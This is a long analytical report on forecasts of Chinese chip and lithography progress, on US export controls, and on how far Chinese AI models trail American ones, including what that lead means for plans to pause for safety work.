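When a question has several possible answers, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2. The crowd scored 0.43, better than the 0.80 it would have scored by putting 20 percent on each range.

It did much worse on some related questions. The table gives the crowd's probability for each range in brackets.

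| Question | Crowd's favourite | Outcome | Score | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip imports, 2021 | $300–340 billion (46%) | Over $380 billion (8%) | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| Chinese imports of chipmaking tools, 2021 | $30–40 billion (38%) | $40–50 billion (13%) | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| US chip exports to China, first half of 2021 | $4.5–5.1 billion (34%) | Over $5.7 billion (11%) | 1.02 | 0.80 |
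| Share of SMIC's 2021 revenue from 28 nm or finer | 12–15% (21%) | 15.1% (18%) | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Chinese chip imports, 2022 | $380–410 billion (40%) | Over $410 billion (36%) | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Chinese imports of chipmaking tools, 2022 | $35–45 billion (53%) | $35–45 billion (53%) | 0.31 | 0.80 |

The crowd would have done better on its three worst questions by giving every range the same odds. The RAND Forecasting Initiative put the crowd's average forecast for chip imports in 2021 at $325 billion, at least 14 percent too low. The average for tool imports in 2021 was $33 billion, but the true figure was at least $40 billion. The crowd also guessed too low on American chip exports and SMIC's revenue, and the range it thought most likely for chip imports in 2022 was one below the correct range. Including toolmakers' revenue, the outcome was above the range the crowd thought most likely on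 five of seven questions and below it on none.

These five errors are not independent evidence, because most of the forecasts date from the winter of 2020–21 or the following summer, and a chip shortage then pushed up trade in chips and tools worldwide. The crowd may have underestimated the shortage more than it underestimated China. The good score for tool imports in 2022 also overstates the crowd's accuracy, since that question stayed open until 1 January 2023, after most of the year's trade had happened.

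Even so, a policymaker who relied on the crowd's forecasts to judge the controls would have expected less Chinese capacity than there turned out to be, because tools bought in 2021 went into factories that were running by 2023.

Forecasters did better at predicting what the US government would do in the near term. In 2020 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States would put SMIC on its trade blacklist within weeks, and forecasters correctly thought it unlikely, giving it an 18 percent chance. The initiative also asked how many of five other Chinese chipmakers would face new controls in 2021, and forecasters gave 64 percent to the correct answer, none. Both questions covered periods that ended before the October 2022 rules.

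The pessimists were right on RAND's questions about Chinese lithography. In March 2022 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading maker of lithography machines, would list a new machine on its website that year. SMEE's best machine was then for 90 nm chips. The crowd put the chance at 3 percent, and SMEE listed nothing, so the forecast earned a nearly perfect score of 0.002. Optimists had expected much more. In 2021 RAND's question on SMIC's revenue had noted that a 28 nm machine from SMEE was due by the end of that year. Tom's Hardware's *China's First 28nm Lithography Tool to Be Delivered This Year* later reported a promise for the end of 2023. In 2026 the AI Futures Project found that the machine seemed to exist mostly in statements and rumours.

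In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether any Chinese organisation would produce an immersion DUV machine fit for high-volume manufacturing before 2026, meaning one that processes at least 140 wafers an hour, about half the speed of ASML's latest model. The crowd put the probability at 37 percent. RAND had decided in advance not to score the question, but the answer was almost certainly no, because Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes low-volume production as only just beginning in July 2026. If so, the crowd's forecast scores 0.27, which is better than the 0.50 for even odds but much worse than its score on SMEE. ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), which summarises RAND's comparison, reports that a panel of experts given the same question was slightly more accurate.

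### "Crippled" and "failed"

Anyone who expected the controls to cripple Chinese chipmaking as a whole was wrong. Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025) reports that China's chip manufacturing revenue rose 144 percent between 2018 and 2024, or about 16 percent a year. Growth was strongest in older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly did not cover. CSIS estimates that China has about half of the world's capacity to make them.

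The best statistic for the opposite view is that China's output of integrated circuits fell 9.8 percent in 2022. CSIS connects this drop to the controls, but the main ones came in October, too late in the year to have caused most of it.

Patel and colleagues declared in September 2023 that the controls had already failed. They were right that the controls leaked. Equipment makers were selling SMIC nearly everything it wanted, often for factories that were supposedly making 28 nm chips, and the sales continued. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, each of the big toolmakers also more than doubled the share of its revenue from Chinese state-owned firms.

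But the controls did keep SMIC from the newest nodes. In 2026 it was still at 7 nm, while TSMC was producing at 2 nm. TechInsights put SMIC four years behind in 2023 and six years behind after examining its latest process. The lag grew by two years in three years or less, so SMIC covered at most one year of TSMC's progress in that time. A ban on EUV should have this effect, because SMIC could copy only the advances TSMC had made without EUV.

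People who debated whether the controls had "failed" also disagreed about what the controls were for. CSIS writes that they limited China at the most advanced nodes but made its companies much more willing to buy Chinese equipment. Domestic firms had 10 to 15 percent of China's equipment market before the controls tightened and 35 percent in 2025. CSIS credits the controls with much of this change, though the state was also spending heavily and telling companies to buy Chinese equipment. A government that wanted to slow Chinese AI for a few years could therefore judge the controls a success, while one that wanted to keep China dependent on foreign tools could judge them a failure.

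The Chinese government's targets can also be checked against results, although a target is partly meant to motivate. In its Made in China 2025 plan, it aimed for 70 percent of the country's chips to come from domestic sources by the end of 2025, and the share reached about 30 percent. But it beat its 30 percent target for chipmaking equipment.

### Which way the errors lean

| Forecast | What it was about | Outcome | Verdict |
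|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm is possible without EUV (SemiAnalysis, January 2023) | Whether it can be made | SMIC in volume production in 2023 | Right |
| True 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026 under unchanged rules (Patel and colleagues, 2023) | Whether it can be made, and yield | No viable yield in 2026, and rules tightened | Too early, but the condition failed |
| A100-class AI chips in volume by September 2025 (Patel and colleagues, 2023) | Volume | Nine firms past 10,000 shipments or orders by 2026 | Broadly right, though vague |
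| Controls have already failed (Patel and colleagues, 2023) | Effect of the controls | Tools kept flowing, but the lag grew | Half right |
| 70 percent of chips home-made by 2025 (Chinese government) | Volume | About 30 percent | Far too high |
| 30 percent of chipmaking equipment home-made by 2025 (Chinese government) | Volume | 35 percent | Slightly too low |
| Chinese chip and tool imports in 2021 (RAND crowd) | Trade | Well above the favourite range | Too low |
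| New SMEE machine listed in 2022, 3 percent (RAND crowd) | Whether it can be made | None listed | Right |

Optimistic forecasts about China were most accurate when success meant repeating what others had done, using machines that China could still buy. SMIC's 7 nm chip is the clearest example. The sales and import figures also fit this pattern, since Chinese firms with plenty of money bought whatever was for sale. Pessimists were most accurate when success required a machine that China could neither buy nor yet make, as with SMEE's missing scanner and, so far, the 5 nm chip.

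Optimists were mostly wrong about yield and volume, usually because they assumed that making a working chip solved the problem. Pessimists tended to make the opposite mistake, treating poor yield as proof that a chip could not be made or that no one would pay for it. A company selling phones in a competitive market might abandon a process that wastes two-thirds of its large chips, but Huawei could not buy better chips, and the Chinese state was willing to cover much of the cost.

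## Forecasting when China will make its own advanced lithography machines

SMIC makes its best chips on machines from ASML, so forecasts of China's advanced chip output depend largely on whether China can get more of these machines or build its own. Chinese companies imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. They cannot buy EUV machines, but they can still buy one immersion model capable of 7 nm work, the NXT:1980Di, as long as the Dutch government permits it. In April 2026 members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would ban immersion sales to SMIC and four other Chinese companies and end the servicing of machines they already own.

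Chinese toolmakers have done much better with other equipment than with lithography. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2025 they supplied more than 40 percent of the etching and film-deposition tools that Chinese factories bought, but only 18 percent of the lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging. Lithography machines are harder to copy partly because they need so many specialised parts. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

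The size of the hardware gap could depend on when China has its own EUV machine in commercial use. TSMC first made 5 nm chips in 2020. If SMIC has to wait for a Chinese EUV machine to do the same, it would be ten years behind if the machine enters commercial use in 2030, or 18 years behind if that happens in 2038.

### Two methods and their dates

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project published one of the few detailed public forecasts of when China will make its own advanced lithography machines, written jointly with The Substrate. It estimates when Chinese immersion DUV machines will make 7 nm chips and when Chinese EUV machines will make 5 nm chips, in both cases in large-scale commercial production. The first milestone would let China produce more AI chips, and the second would let it produce better ones.

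Their first method takes the time the global industry needed to develop a technology and adds it to the year Chinese development began. Nikon delivered the first DUV research machine in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion machines in 2018, 30 years later. SMEE was founded in 2002, so the earliest forecast for a Chinese equivalent is 2032. The latest forecast starts from the first commercial machines with a krypton fluoride laser, an early kind of DUV. ASML shipped its first in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm production, and SMEE sold its first in 2011, which gives 2038.

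The second method matches China's best current machine to an earlier ASML machine. In 2025 a Chinese government project had a prototype that emitted EUV light but had not made working chips. The forecasters judged it similar to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. TSMC began 5 nm production 12 to 14 years after those machines shipped. At that pace, China would reach 5 nm production between 2037 and 2039.

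| Milestone | Method | Time the leaders took | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Whole industry | 27–30 years | 2002 or 2011 | 2032–2038 |
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Matching machines | 8–11 years | 2025 | 2033–2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Whole industry | 23 years | 2015 or 2021 | 2038–2044 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Matching machines | 12–14 years | 2025 | 2037–2039 |

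Both methods in effect assume a constant lag. SMEE started 14 years after Nikon's first machine, and the forecast of 2032 is 14 years after TSMC's 7 nm production. The Chinese EUV prototype came 17 to 19 years after ASML's, and the forecast of 2037 to 2039 is 17 to 19 years after 2020. A constant lag would have matched most of the CIA's results for Soviet computing but would have been badly wrong for Japanese and Korean memory chips.

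### How much depends on the starting dates

The forecasters got 2032 by pairing Nikon's delivery of a working machine with the 2002 founding of a company that did not yet have one. Pairing two foundings gives 2036, because ASML was founded in 1984, 34 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. Even with the forecasters' own dates, swapping the pairs gives 2029 (27 years after 2002) and 2041 (30 years after 2011), which widens the range from six years to 12.

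The EUV dates are just as sensitive to the chosen start year. The forecasters started counting in 2015, when the Made in China 2025 plan made domestic EUV a goal, or in 2021, when Huawei and others stepped up their work. But Chinese institutes had an experimental EUV set-up in 2002 and a state research project from 2008. Counting 23 years from 2008 gives 2031, seven years before the earliest date in the forecast. Counting from 2002 gives 2025, which was wrong. It is sensible to start counting when an effort became serious, but analysts can disagree by a decade about when that was.

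The second method avoids this problem but requires judging how advanced a secret machine is. Matching the Chinese prototype to ASML's position in 2006–2008 may overstate China's progress, because ASML was already shipping machines to customers then, while the prototype was still in the laboratory and had not exposed a wafer. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reports one analyst's comparison to the earlier date, which would move the forecast to 2041.

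ASML is also nearly the whole sample. It had 98.7 percent of the immersion market in 2024 and is the only company to have commercialised EUV. Canon and Nikon tried EUV and failed, so the 23-year figure comes from the one company that succeeded, and a typical attempt might never succeed. For immersion DUV, ASML's timeline could instead overstate how long China will need. Chipmakers did not want 7 nm production until the late 2010s, so ASML may have spent some of the 11 years after 2007 waiting for demand that already exists in China.

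### Whether China would match ASML's pace

Ryad's developers took as long to copy IBM's machines as IBM had taken to design them, while Samsung moved through memory generations about one and a half times as fast as the leaders had. Soviet microprocessor makers were slower than both, covering at most six years of American progress in the eight years after 1984. The machine-matching method gives very different dates depending on which of these three speeds is used.

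| Pace compared with ASML's | Precedent | 7 nm with DUV | 5 nm with EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | Samsung's memory chips | 2030–2032 | 2033–2034 |
| The same | Ryad mainframes | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| Three-quarters as fast | Soviet microprocessors | 2036–2040 | 2041–2044 |

Samsung bought nearly all its equipment abroad, whereas China's lithography companies are trying to make the equipment themselves. ASML's contracts also forbid its core suppliers to provide EUV components to anyone else. This makes the Chinese companies more like Ryad's developers, who had to adapt a foreign design to what their own factories could make. But planners rewarded Ryad's factories for quantity, while Chinese lithography companies have customers who badly need better machines.

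Samsung's pace is more plausible for immersion DUV than for EUV. Chinese engineers can take apart immersion machines China already owns, and Chinese chipmakers have years of experience running them. For EUV, they have only salvaged and second-hand parts, and no Chinese factory has ever run an EUV production line.

### Reasons for earlier and later dates

The AI Futures Project presented its dates as a starting point and listed reasons to move them. One reason for earlier dates is that Chinese engineers can avoid repeating ASML's mistakes. ASML tried xenon in its EUV light source before it switched to tin droplets, and Chinese engineers already know that tin works.

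China has also hired people with the necessary experience. Sources in the government's EUV project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML employees. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed seven industry experts on what China most needed to make chip equipment. They rated skilled people about as important as the combination of investment, blueprints and machines to inspect.

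The prototype reportedly contains parts from older ASML machines, along with others that intermediary companies bought second-hand. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and rebuild them, with bonuses for success. This helps research, but nobody can equip a production line with second-hand parts. The parts and the former employees had already helped to produce the 2025 prototype. An analyst who estimates a date by comparing that prototype with ASML's past progress, then moves the date earlier because of the parts and employees, is partly counting the same help twice.

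State money is a stronger reason. The third phase of China's main chip investment fund has about $48 billion and explicitly targets lithography. Chinese suppliers know that the government wants EUV, whereas ASML's suppliers had to guess whether it would ever be profitable. Chinese demand could also exceed 100 EUV machines a year, compared with the tens a year that ASML sold at first.

Chinese engineers will also have AI tools that ASML did not have in the 2010s. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which AI agents can help write, and better simulation could replace some physical experiments. The forecasters thought this effect was too uncertain to estimate in years. Much of the work would still consist of testing materials and processes, which software can speed up only to a limited extent.

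The best reason to expect later dates is that Chinese suppliers are weak. ASML could rely on Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, both world leaders before work on EUV began. Chinese producers make less than 1 percent of the photoresist (the light-sensitive layer on the wafer) used in the country's DUV machines. A delay in any one important component would hold up the whole machine.

Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to use domestic machines. SMEE has sold hardly any of its 90 nm machines, and in 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that such equipment was "only theoretically usable". To find out what goes wrong, toolmakers need customers to run real wafers. TSMC worked so closely with ASML on EUV that a TSMC director called them "one team", and TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in ASML. Chinese chipmakers have less experience and may find it harder to tell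 whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer.

This reluctance probably matters less than it did. Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers. SMIC also has reason to want Chinese machines because it can't buy new immersion machines for its advanced factories.

### Prototypes and rival forecasts

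Many forecasts of Chinese EUV machines look much more optimistic than the June forecast, but most of them concern an easier milestone. ASML had a working EUV machine for 13 years before the technology was ready for commercial production. According to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, it shipped its first sample machines in 2006, and TSMC and Samsung began using EUV to make the most advanced chips in 2019.

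In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial for 13 years, so Patel's EUV forecast for 2030 and the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2038 could both be right. By the June forecasters' method, China should have a full EUV prototype between 2027 and 2029, because ASML finished its prototype in 2010, two to four years after its demonstration machines.

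The Chinese government wants its EUV prototype to produce chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Those would probably be test chips. The government has missed earlier targets. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes a 2015 roadmap that aimed for half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines to be Chinese-made before 2020, immersion DUV before 2025 and EUV before 2030. SMEE's poor sales of 90 nm machines show that the government missed the first target, and the first Chinese immersion machines for chip factories were still in testing in 2025.

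ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the ban on EUV sales would leave China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind, according to TrendForce. If that lag stayed constant, China would reach 5 nm production, which TSMC achieved in 2020, between 2030 and 2035. This is earlier than any of the AI Futures Project's EUV dates. Goldman Sachs analysts estimated a 20-year lag for SMEE alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools*.

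The most extreme forecasts came from social media, where a picture of a machine marked "EUV" circulated in early 2025 with predictions that China would mass-produce EUV systems in 2026. No primary source confirmed the story, and heise online's *Lithography systems* judged the predictions unrealistic.

In January 2026 the chip analyst Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights gave better than even odds that China's EUV tool would prove by the end of the year to be no more than a "light bulb", presumably meaning that it would produce EUV light but no chips (Hutcheson, 2026, *The Chip Insider's Strategic Forecast for 2026*). The prediction looks right so far, since the prototype had still not exposed a wafer by August. By Hutcheson's own count, three of five such predictions for 2025 came true, one was wrong and one was mixed.

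In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its output as 15 watts. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, roughly 40 times as much. Experts interviewed for Jo's (2026) *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought the announcements might be meant to persuade Washington and its allies that export controls were pointless.

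| Forecaster | Date for Chinese EUV | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, roadmap of 2015 | Before 2030 | Domestic machines |
| Fouquet, 2024, with a constant lag | 2030–2035 | Commercial 5 nm production |
| Chinese government, reported in 2025 | 2028 | First chips from the prototype |
| Patel, March 2026 | By 2030 | Pre-commercial machines |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 2037–2044 | Commercial 5 nm production |
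| Langdao Silex, October 2026 | 2029–2031 | Commercial light source |
| Experts in Jo, October 2026 | After 2036 | Viable machine |

### RAND's panel and crowd

RAND asked a crowd and a panel of experts for probabilities on the same two questions. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, helped write the questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative put them to its public forecasters from 22 October to 30 November 2024. The experts used the Delphi method, in which panel members usually give separate estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates.

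Crowd forecasters gave a 37 percent chance of Chinese immersion DUV machines before 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) asked about an EUV machine that could process 90 wafers an hour, about half the speed of ASML's latest model, before 2030. Machines for research or demonstration would not count. The crowd gave this a 45 percent chance.

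RAND published its comparison in May 2026. ThinkTankWeekly reports that the two groups named similar influences on China's progress, but the panel put more weight on how little time was left and was slightly more accurate. Only the DUV question had reached its deadline by then, so this finding rests on a single event. If the panel had forecast 30 percent, for example, it would have scored 0.18 to the crowd's 0.27, and a difference of that size on one question is almost no evidence about which method is better.

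The crowd's 45 percent for EUV is hard to reconcile with the June forecast. RAND's question was a little easier, because it did not require 5 nm chips or large-scale use. But ASML began shipping its first high-volume EUV machine in 2017, and if China's lag stays at 17 to 19 years, it will have an equivalent between 2034 and 2036. If China has no such machine by 2030, the crowd will score 0.41, and a forecaster who followed the base rate and gave 5 percent would score 0.005. If China does have one, the scores will be 0.61 and 1.81.

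### News since the June forecast

In late July 2026, a month after the forecast came out, the press reported that China had begun making its own immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five for testing in chip factories.

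ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented this as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, but the project's forecast was about large-scale 7 nm production, and the machines Aishengna delivered still had to pass tests. The forecast had already taken into account a report that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027.

Their method can be rerun with this news. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng design to ASML's NXT:1950i, which the AI Futures Project dates to 2009. If Aishengna's 2026 machines are as good as the NXT:1950i, the lag is 17 years instead of 18, and the forecast for 7 nm production moves from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035. If the machines need another year of testing first, the forecast stays the same. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) still gave 2038 as the date by which China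 would have a viable machine for 7 nm, the latest date in the June range.

The volumes are also small. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) reports that ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025, so even 20 Chinese machines would equal only about 15 percent of that year's shipments. Aishengna depends on Japanese parts, and delays in getting them limited production in 2026 to about five machines. Future export controls could cut off those parts, so the plan for 2027 depends partly on Japanese policy.

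In November SMEE said that its machines for making chips, as opposed to packaging them, were entering volume production with more than 90 percent of their key components from Chinese suppliers, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). If true, this weakens the argument about poor suppliers, at least for the older kinds of machine that SMEE has sold so far. But SMEE would still depend heavily on foreign suppliers if the remaining components included one the machines can't work without, such as the lens.

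The best evidence in the next two years will come from chipmakers. If SMIC publishes yields from production wafers printed on Aishengna's machines, and Aishengna delivers close to 20 machines in 2027, forecasts that assume a constant lag will start to look too pessimistic for DUV. For EUV, the first such sign would be a wafer exposed by the Shenzhen prototype before 2028.

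## Strategies that depend on keeping a lead

If China cannot make its own EUV machines until the late 2030s, the United States and its allies can expect to have better chips for another decade. Governments and AI companies already plan around such a lead. Most want to keep it for as long as possible, but a few hope to use part of it to slow down at a dangerous moment and work on safety. Those few need a better estimate of the lead than the others do, because the rival would move ahead if they paused for longer than the lead lasts.

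### How far ahead to stay

For years American officials aimed to keep China a couple of chip generations behind, which meant a lag of roughly four years at TSMC's pace of about two years a generation. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change. He called the old approach a "sliding scale" and argued that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The broadest chip controls followed three weeks later.

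Under a sliding scale, a rival that buys everything on offer stays a constant few years behind. If the limit stays fixed while the leader advances, the rival's lag grows by a year every year, unless it gets past the limit on its own. The 2022 aim can be met only as long as the rival can't do that, and Huawei was selling a phone with a Chinese 7 nm chip within a year.

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology policy, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that officials never worked out what counted as advanced. He points out that the 2022 rules set the threshold for chip factories at 14 to 16 nm, when leading manufacturers were already at 5 nm. Officials changed the threshold for AI chips in October 2023, after Nvidia had modified its products to stay below the first one. In April 2025 they restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay below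 the second. Triolo would prefer a sliding scale with regular updates, which would keep American firms in the Chinese market and let them see what Chinese firms were doing.

The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened export controls. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial for chips such as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Sellers had to certify that American customers had enough supply and submit the chips to testing in the United States. Triolo wrote that, because of these conditions, officials had not approved any exports by late February. The administration then tightened controls in November on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

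### Spending the lead on safety

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that democracies with a clear lead might use part of it to learn to see what goes on inside AI models before building much more powerful ones. He thought well-enforced export controls could provide a lead of one or two years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two would leave time for safety work, while a lead of a month or two would not.

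A rival's lag is the time it needs to reach the leader's present level, so the leader can pause for that long without losing first place. When the rival catches up, the leader has to resume, persuade the rival to stop too, or accept second place.

The leader doesn't have to use its lead this way. Triolo describes a common argument among supporters of the controls, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and might even force regime change on the loser. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to keep going with whatever lead there is.

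A national lead is also shared among competing companies. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model only 30 days before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the dates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01. If Anthropic had paused for a year because the US was ahead of China, it would have lost first place to OpenAI within weeks. For the US to use its lead to pause, the government or the companies themselves would have to stop all the leading American developers at once.

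### From chips to models

Amodei's argument relies on export controls, which act on chips, to produce a lead in models. Chips matter because developers need enormous amounts of computing both to train a model and to run the experiments that improve the next one. A lab's effective computing power can be written as

E = N × Q × A

where N is the number of chips it can use, Q is the useful work each chip does in a year, and A is how much capability its algorithms get out of each unit of work.

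Denying China immersion DUV machines limits how many chips it can make, and denying it EUV machines limits how good those chips are. Quantity can partly make up for quality. A lab whose chips are a third as good can use three times as many, but it pays for more electricity and has to keep a larger network of machines working together.

How many months a shortage of E is worth depends on how fast the leader is moving. If the leader has R times as much effective computing power, and its own grows by a factor of g each year, the follower's lag is

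12 × log R / log g months

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Suppose R, the ratio of the leader's effective computing power to the follower's, is 10, and the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold a year. The follower is then 12 months behind. If the follower finds algorithms twice as efficient, R falls to 5 and the lag to about 8 months. If instead the leader's growth slows to threefold a year, R stays at 10 and the lag is 25 months. The growth rates are invented, but they show how the same chip shortage can mean a lag of eight months or two years.

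Algorithms are hard to withhold because researchers publish them and change jobs. In *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, Osmonbekov (2026) attributes some of the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models to greater efficiency. In November the Chinese lab Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) released a model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The company itself claims that a new design lets it match models with two or three trillion.

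A Chinese lab can also use foreign chips, whether Nvidia chips it bought before the controls, smuggled chips, or chips in another country. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the New York Times reported that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba. Alibaba's engineers had no disadvantage in Q for work done there, regardless of what SMIC could manufacture.

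Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. According to 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million conversations with its Claude models that looked like distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among the companies responsible. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Moonshot, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, denied in July that its newest model owed its performance to distillation. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributed to any model's performance.

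Distillation resembles the copying that produced the Soviet Ryad computers, but takes months instead of years. If a leader paused, its best released models would also still be on sale for rivals to learn from.

China has many ways around its shortage of domestic chips, so its lag in hardware can differ widely from its lag in AI models. TechInsights put SMIC six years behind TSMC, while most estimates put Chinese models less than a year behind American ones. If China made better chips but lost access to the ones it rents, its chip industry could catch up while its models fell further behind.

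Besides training models, labs need chips to serve customers and to run many copies of a model at once, so two labs with equally good models may still differ tenfold in how much work those models can do. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, that difference could later lead to a gap in model quality.

### How many months behind

Every leading model since 2023 on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months.

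The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) puts the gap between leading US and Chinese models at about eight months. In April, it tested DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and found it about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked comparable to models only two months old.

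The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI rates models on a scale where each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times higher. The scale predicts that V4 solves a task 88 percent of the time if GPT-5.5 solves it 99 percent of the time, but only 7 percent of the time if GPT-5.5 solves it half the time. Tests on which the leading models score near 100 percent therefore understate how far behind a follower is. GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent and V4 scored 97 percent on one mathematics competition, but they scored 78 and 44 percent on an unpublished programming test.

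A percentage gap is therefore a poor guide to a lead in time. Stanford University's AI Index put the top American model 2.7 percent ahead of the top Chinese one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). CAISI's result is harder for developers to influence, because the agency chose its tests before seeing the scores and included two that are not public.

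In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and several observers said China had drawn level with the United States in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat every American model in tests of front-end coding, the part of software that users see. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed K3 behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as saying that China had caught up. Fable 5 had come out 37 days before K3, so by that ranking the lag was about five weeks.

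One week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the British and American government institutes, found K3 well behind the best American models at attacking computer systems. On 41 tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes did not estimate the lag in months, but their result matters more than a coding ranking to a government worried about cyberattacks.

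| Comparison | Lag of the follower |
|---|---|
| Chinese models on Epoch AI's index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models on Epoch AI's index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's tests, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 on DeepSeek's chosen tests | About 2 months |
| Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's ranking, July 2026 | About 5 weeks |

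These comparisons use released models, so they understate the American lead if American labs are keeping more capable models to themselves than Chinese labs are. A plan that depends on the lead has to allow for this, but labs in both countries keep the information needed to measure the difference secret.

The gap may be shrinking slowly, but the trend is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute put open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's range of 4 to 14 months is wide enough that a change of a few months in either direction may not last.

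### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into effect a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not import. BIS (2026) said the rule was intended to keep remote access from undermining the controls on physical shipments.

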